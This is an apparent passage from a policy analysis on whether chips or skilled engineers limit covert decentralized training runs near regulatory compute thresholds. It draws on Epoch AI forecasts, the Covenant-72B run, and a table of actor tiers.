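A buyer who waits or pays more will usually get chips, because an H100 works equally well for any owner. Engineers, however, care who employs them. The $500,000 salary is for a lawful job that an engineer can list on a CV. A covert employer would also have to compensate engineers for legal risk and damage to their careers. If that made each engineer five times as expensive, ten would cost $25 million a year, more than the chips for a 10^25 FLOP run at $2.50 per chip-hour. Some engineers would refuse at any salary.

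An input can also be essential even if it makes up a small share of the total cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on how AI might speed up its own development, explains that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how hard it is to substitute one for another. For example, an anaesthetist's fee may be a small part of the cost of an operation, but more surgical equipment can't replace the anaesthetist.

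Extra chips can make up for weak engineering up to a point. A mediocre team that needs twice the machine time pays an extra $1.7 million for a 10^24 FLOP run and $17 million for a 10^25 FLOP run. Hiring good engineers for $5 million therefore saves money on the larger run, but on the smaller one the extra machine time costs less. Skill becomes indispensable only when the merged model stops improving, because extra chips can't fix that.

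### The case that chips are the limit

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that a lack of computing power would limit decentralized developers before a lack of methods did. Their largest runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than the biggest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. But the largest decentralized run had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, or 600,000-fold in total, while the frontier was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

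Epoch AI doubts that they will, judging by how much hardware other networks have gathered. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. Bitcoin's machines are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Decentralized runs could therefore become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they were. Epoch AI thinks this leaves room for three to six more years of growth at the present rate, but at 20-fold a year, growing by a factor of 50 takes about 16 months and by a factor of 5,000 less than three years.

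The forecast is that decentralized training will not reach the frontier this decade. The threshold matters more for oversight, and it stays fixed while the frontier moves. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 21 below the European threshold. On the trend that Epoch AI measured, closing that gap would take roughly one more year of growth. A decentralized run could therefore cross the threshold in 2027 even if the forecast is correct. However, nobody seems to have announced a larger decentralized run in the seven months since Covenant-72B appeared, so growth may be slowing. The trend also comes from projects that recruit openly, which a covert developer could not do.

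Kryś and colleagues reach a similar view with a different argument. They argue that low-communication training changes how a developer can use its computing power, but not how much it needs. The largest companies can adopt any method that a small team invents, so better methods keep the companies with the most chips ahead. Fast memory alone accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future.

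In Transformer, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Every connection adds a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and over long distances even the speed of light in fibre becomes a limit. Citing Heim and Pilz, Erdil wrote that about a dozen companies own enough chips, but that each site would still be too big to keep secret and outsiders could easily track the cable-laying. The argument fits ordinary synchronized training well, but it fits low-communication training less well. Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger than any Erdil could cite, has since been trained over ordinary links. Erdil expected reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, to be easier to spread out because the chips exchange fewer updates, but cautioned that researchers did not yet understand it well.

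Two broader sources also put chips first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international panel of experts, calls access to computing power a main driver of the gap in AI research between countries, and lists the concentration of skilled people as a further contributor. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 conversations and data in five. One participant called human time "one massive binding constraint", but said it would disappear once AI could do the work. Both sources concern the pace of new research, so they are less relevant to a team that repeats a published method.

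### The case that people are the limit

One argument that skill is the barrier is that Epoch AI and Rahman both assume the engineering skill is available. Rahman also extrapolates from published experiments to models 10 to 300 times larger, and no one yet knows which settings work at those sizes. The Covenant organisers had to correct their run twice. A team training a larger model should expect more surprises, which a forecast based on hardware prices would not include.

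The price of a run gives only weak support to the view that engineering talent is the limit. Thousands of companies outside the AI industry could find $25 million, and far fewer have trained a model at the European threshold. If a run took only money and chips, one might expect more of them to have tried. But most companies have no reason to train a large model, so their inaction is equally consistent with competent engineers being plentiful.

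The argument also seems to get stronger over time. A threshold is a fixed number, while the computing that a dollar of hardware buys has been growing by a factor of about 1.37 a year, a rate that Rahman takes from Epoch AI. Five years of that growth would cut the $17 million to about $3.6 million. The decline is not steady, since rents rose in 2026, but in the long run money and chips should hold back fewer actors, leaving skill as the remaining barrier.

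Engineering talent will outlast chips as a limit only if skill spreads more slowly than chips get cheaper, and so far it seems to be spreading faster. Prime Intellect reproduced DiLoCo within eight months of publication. The Covenant team went from its first small model to its finished large one in ten months. Coding agents may already have reduced the number of people a run needs. At this rate the skill barrier would wear away within a year or two, while chips get cheaper by only about a third a year.

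There is no public example of an actor that had enough money and enough familiar chips but failed for lack of skilled people. Such failures would seldom become public, so this is only weak evidence against the view that talent is the limit. The one striking case for that view is DeepSeek's reported failure to train on Huawei's chips. If the account is accurate, more of the same chips would not have helped. But DeepSeek had experienced engineers, and its difficulty was with unfamiliar hardware.

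### Covenant-72B under the binding test

Covenant-72B had nine authors with the skill to train the model but not the chips, so they relied on outside peers for machines. Going by the amount of text that each peer processed, the run needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, or 81 days at its normal pace. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round. If each had the minimum of eight B200 chips, the run used about 263,000 GPU-hours.

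Renting those hours would cost about $1.8 million at the September 2026 price of $6.75 an hour that 정 gives for a B200. During the run it would have cost perhaps half that, because B200 rents rose 120% after January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nine engineers at $500,000 a year, paid for the ten months from the first small model to the finished one, would have cost $3.75 million. For a run of this size, the engineers would therefore have cost more than renting the chips.

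Chips were the binding constraint here. Together, the contributing peers delivered about 7 × 10^16 useful FLOP per second. At that pace, reaching the European threshold would have taken more than four and a half years. Ten times the chips would have cut this to five or six months, if the method still worked with far more learners or far bigger ones.

Ten extra experts could have done much less. An average of 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and about 30% of that work went unused because some of it failed the organisers' checks and they capped each merge at 20 peers. Even if the experts had made every discarded update usable, the run would have sped up by at most 44%, and it was a factor of 21 short of the threshold. The organisers also report that low turnout forced them to change the learning-rate schedule, which points to a shortage of machines.

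Epoch AI had estimated the same network's throughput at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. This estimate is 13 times the average that the run achieved, and probably reflects what the machines could do in theory. If so, the run's actual throughput was several thousand times less than a frontier data centre's.

A covert team could not borrow strangers' chips in this way. It would have to rent or buy every machine itself, so its chip shortage would be worse than Covenant's.

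### The four tiers

The table below shows what would change for each actor tier if ten people with experience of such runs joined, with everything else fixed, and what would change if the actor instead had ten times the chips, paid for by somebody else. The budgets are the tiers' upper limits, at $2.50 an hour. The second tier and the state programmes each have two rows because the results depend on whether the actor already has specialists.

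| Actor | Largest run its budget buys | Would ten experts help? | Would ten times the chips help? | Likely binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Hardly, since it could not pay for a larger run | Yes, but only to about 6 × 10^24 | Money and chips |
| Small firm with specialists | About 5 × 10^25 | A little, through less waste | Yes | Chips |
| Small firm or criminal organisation without specialists | About 5 × 10^25 | Yes, if it can get the chips | No, since it could not use them well | People |
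| Well-funded company | 10^26 and above | Hardly, since it employs hundreds | Yes, by moving it closer to the frontier | Chips and electricity |
| State with a large AI industry | Whatever it chooses | Hardly | Yes | Chips |
| State without one | Whatever it chooses | Yes, at first | Not without people to run them | People |

Money is fairly clearly what stops a small group. Even if it spent its whole million dollars on chips, it would fall short of the European threshold by a factor of 17. Ten experts at market salaries would cost five times its budget, and even if they worked for free, the group could not afford a larger training run.

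The talent view describes the second tier of actors best. A firm with about $25 million or more could pay for chips and staff at the European threshold. If it has no one who has trained a large model, its first few experienced engineers matter more than anything else it buys. It also has to find about 800 H100s for a year, in a market where SemiAnalysis had trouble finding 64, and it is short of people alone only after it has found those chips. A criminal organisation is likely to be short of both people and chips, since it would struggle to recruit experts and would have to deal with cloud companies that, as Transformer notes, record how their customers use the machines.

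Which actors this covers depends on the threshold. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, the computing costs about $1.7 million, which almost every firm in the second tier could afford. With money no longer an obstacle, a lack of people could stop more firms. But a run that size also takes less skill, and nine people with borrowed chips have already trained a model with half that computation. At 10^26 FLOP, the computing costs $174 million, more than any second-tier firm could afford. The companies that can afford it can also hire openly, so a shortage of people would probably only delay them.

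A treaty of the kind MIRI proposes would also leave few chips for an undeclared run. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI expects the parties to locate and track a very large share of existing AI chips at the outset. For most actors, an effective chip registry would make chips the binding constraint, however many engineers they had. Without one, preventing covert training would depend more on the shortage of engineers.

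What limits a state varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report* finds AI research concentrated in the United States and China, which have both the engineers and the means to direct them. Ten more experts would be of little use to a state cut off from advanced chips by export controls, but they might greatly help a wealthy state with plenty of chips and no AI industry. Even that state's shortage may not last, because a state that can wait years for results can train its own people if it has machines for them to practise on. India, for example, has increased its concentration of skilled AI talent by 263% since 2016, according to the report.

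### Whether a small actor would want to train at all

Many strong models, including Kimi K3, which came third in Prime Intellect's tuning contest, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. An actor that only wants a capable model can run one of these on rented machines, or adapt it with a little further training, for far less than the $17 million that a training run at the European threshold costs.

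An actor that trained its own model would tend to end up with a worse one than the open models it could download. Clark thought Covenant-72B already looked dated in the month its organisers announced it. A run at the European threshold would use about 20 times more computation and might do much better, but it would still use less than outsiders estimate went into training GPT-4. Open models also make the chips for such a run more expensive. SemiAnalysis lists demand for models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 among the reasons chip rents rose in early 2026.

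A lower-tier actor would therefore need an unusual reason to train from scratch, such as wanting a capability that no downloadable model has. Building such a model would probably take a training run near the frontier, which neither of the lower tiers could pay for. The actors that could are large companies and states, and most of those already employ the engineers or can recruit them. Kryś and colleagues point out that this could change if developers stopped releasing their models, because decentralized training would then become a more important route to advanced systems. Small actors would have more reason to train, and the scarcity of experienced engineers would matter more.
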